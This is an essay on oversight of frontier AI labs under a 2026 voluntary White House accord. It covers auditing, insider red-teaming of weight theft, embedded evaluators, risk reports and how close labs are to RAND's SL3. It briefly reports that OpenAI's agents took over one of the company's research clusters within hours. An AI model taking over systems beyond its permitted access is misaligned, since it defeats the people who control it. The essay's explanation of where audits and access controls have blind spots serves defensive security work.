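The US federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of controls and oversight. A company sets up internal controls on its models, an internal team checks that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses them, and an independent board committee oversees all of this.

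The accord had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some in early December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. SpaceX is listed in place of xAI, which it now owns.

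Hiring an auditor takes less time than completing an audit, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet every deadline and still have no findings to show in February. The accord also creates no new legal requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the companies had already adopted several of the accord's practices.

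As Mascellino describes them, the controls mostly concern the models themselves. Companies are to monitor capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure that models don't break into systems. That covers AI agents well and fits the incidents that several signatories had disclosed that summer. However, an auditor who followed the list literally might never ask how many engineers can copy a checkpoint. The standards due in January would be a good place to add that question.

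### What auditors and testers can establish

A security audit can check a control's design or its operation. To check the design, an auditor reads the access rules and asks whether one person could get around them. To check the operation, the auditor looks at what people did. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for plans to check both, including by reviewing a sample of cases to see whether the controls had worked.

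An audit's chance of finding unapproved access depends on the size of its sample. Suppose a lab granted access to its weights 10,000 times in a year, and 50 of those grants had no valid approval. An auditor who examines 100 grants at random has about a 39 percent chance of finding at least one of the 50. Examining 600 raises the chance to about 95 percent. With good logs, a program could do better by comparing every grant with its approval. Sampling the log can't reveal access that the log didn't record.

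Insider red-teaming can find that kind of gap. The lab gives testers an ordinary engineer's account and laptop, and asks them to take out a decoy checkpoint or to get an unapproved one running. The testers record whether they succeeded, how long it took and when anyone noticed. A success proves that there is a weakness, but failures are only limited evidence of security. Even if 20 independent attempts all fail, the true chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 14 percent, because at that rate all 20 would fail about 5 percent of the time (0.86²⁰). Testers given only a week are also less patient than a spy who has been in the job for two years.

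A published summary of a security test should state, along with the results, which job the testers imitated and what permissions they started with. Testers who start outside the network and fail to get in have tested the defenses against hackers but learned almost nothing about what a member of the training team could do.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive writes that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access similar to an employee's. He wants future US legislation to include embedded evaluators, along with requirements for testing and auditing. An evaluator who can talk to engineers in person can find things that no document mentions, such as a shared password or an approver who never reads requests.

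Embedded evaluators are insiders too. They are new to the lab and unusually interested in how its defenses fail. The lab should vet them and limit their permissions as it would for employees with the same access. In most cases they wouldn't need to read the weights themselves, because they could watch someone else request them.

The other difficulty is independence, since under the accord the auditor works for the company it judges. Anthropic has fairly strict independence rules for reviewers of its risk reports. A reviewing organization can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, individual reviewers can't have close personal ties to anyone there, and the organization's survival shouldn't depend entirely on work for Anthropic and similar companies. Anthropic admits that there are no well-established organizations or procedures for such reviews.

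### Risk reports

A risk report is a company's own account of how dangerous its models are and what it does to address the danger. Anthropic has committed to publishing one every three to six months, and its August 2026 report includes a section on the security of model weights. Anthropic's policy requires it to keep its practices in line with what a report describes, or to record any noteworthy deviation, generally in a later report. Readers can therefore compare two reports and ask why a control has disappeared.

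Anthropic redacts the reports, and details of weight security are obvious candidates for redaction. It must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason. Outside review is required in only two situations. One is when a report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the overall risk. The other is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, asks for a review. The reviewers see a nearly unredacted report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They can disagree publicly but can't reveal confidential details.

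About once a year, a third party also checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether those procedures worked. GovAI seems right that the reports make the company more transparent but still depend largely on self-reporting.

Employees can also check a report's accuracy by comparing it with what they see at work. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy was to give the full text to all staff with regular clearance. It now guarantees the full text to at least 200 employees and gives the others a minimally redacted version, because some of the information is too sensitive to share as widely. The change is a sensible protection against insiders, but fewer people can now notice a false statement. Anthropic lets staff report violations of the policy anonymously and has promised to protect them from retaliation.

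### Numbers a lab could publish

A few well-chosen numbers might be more useful to outsiders than many more pages of description. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed several in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, including a separate count of people with each kind of access, as described earlier.

Such counts are easy to interpret because regulators can compare them with RAND's suggested limits. If a lab disclosed that 400 people could make full copies of its weights, that would be 20 times RAND's figure. Disclosing the number would help a thief very little. A lab should count automated accounts separately, or it could report a fall from 400 people to 40 while giving 2,000 agents the same access.

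Counts of people with access can also mislead, because a company could move people from permanent access to access on request and then report that almost nobody has access. Anthropic's 2025 footnote avoided that problem by treating both groups alike. A lab could also publish how many requests for the weights it received, what share it refused, how long its staff took to notice the last simulated theft, and how old its oldest exception is. The time taken to notice the theft is the most informative of these, because it would show poor monitoring even at a lab with a good access policy.

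### How close labs are to SL3

People who follow the subject often place the leading labs around SL3, but there is little evidence for this. Thiergart's estimate, described earlier, dates from May 2025, and she didn't publish an assessment of any lab to support it. The scenario *AI 2027*, published the month before, imagined a leading lab that was working hard to reach SL3 and had barely begun on defenses against states. Well-informed outsiders wrote it as a forecast, and they hadn't inspected a lab either.

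Public documents partly support these estimates. Anthropic has described requiring a second person's approval, making access temporary and limiting egress, all of which belong in a serious attempt at SL3. Other facts count against the estimates. In early 2026, some of Anthropic's internal work probably still used raw weights instead of the restricted interfaces that RAND wants at that level. In July, OpenAI's agents took over one of the company's research clusters within hours.

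Anthropic's ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 have confusingly similar names, but a company can meet one standard without meeting the other. ASL-3 excluded employees with access to the weights from the threats it covered, and those are the insiders that SL3 adds.

A lab can also meet most of the SL3 measures and still be poorly protected against insiders. If it has adopted 18 of 20 measures but lacks restricted interfaces and a limit on who can make copies, it may do little to stop an engineer, even if it resists a criminal gang quite well. An auditor hired under the accord could compare a lab with RAND's list and publish separate results for outsiders and insiders, without revealing which measures were missing.
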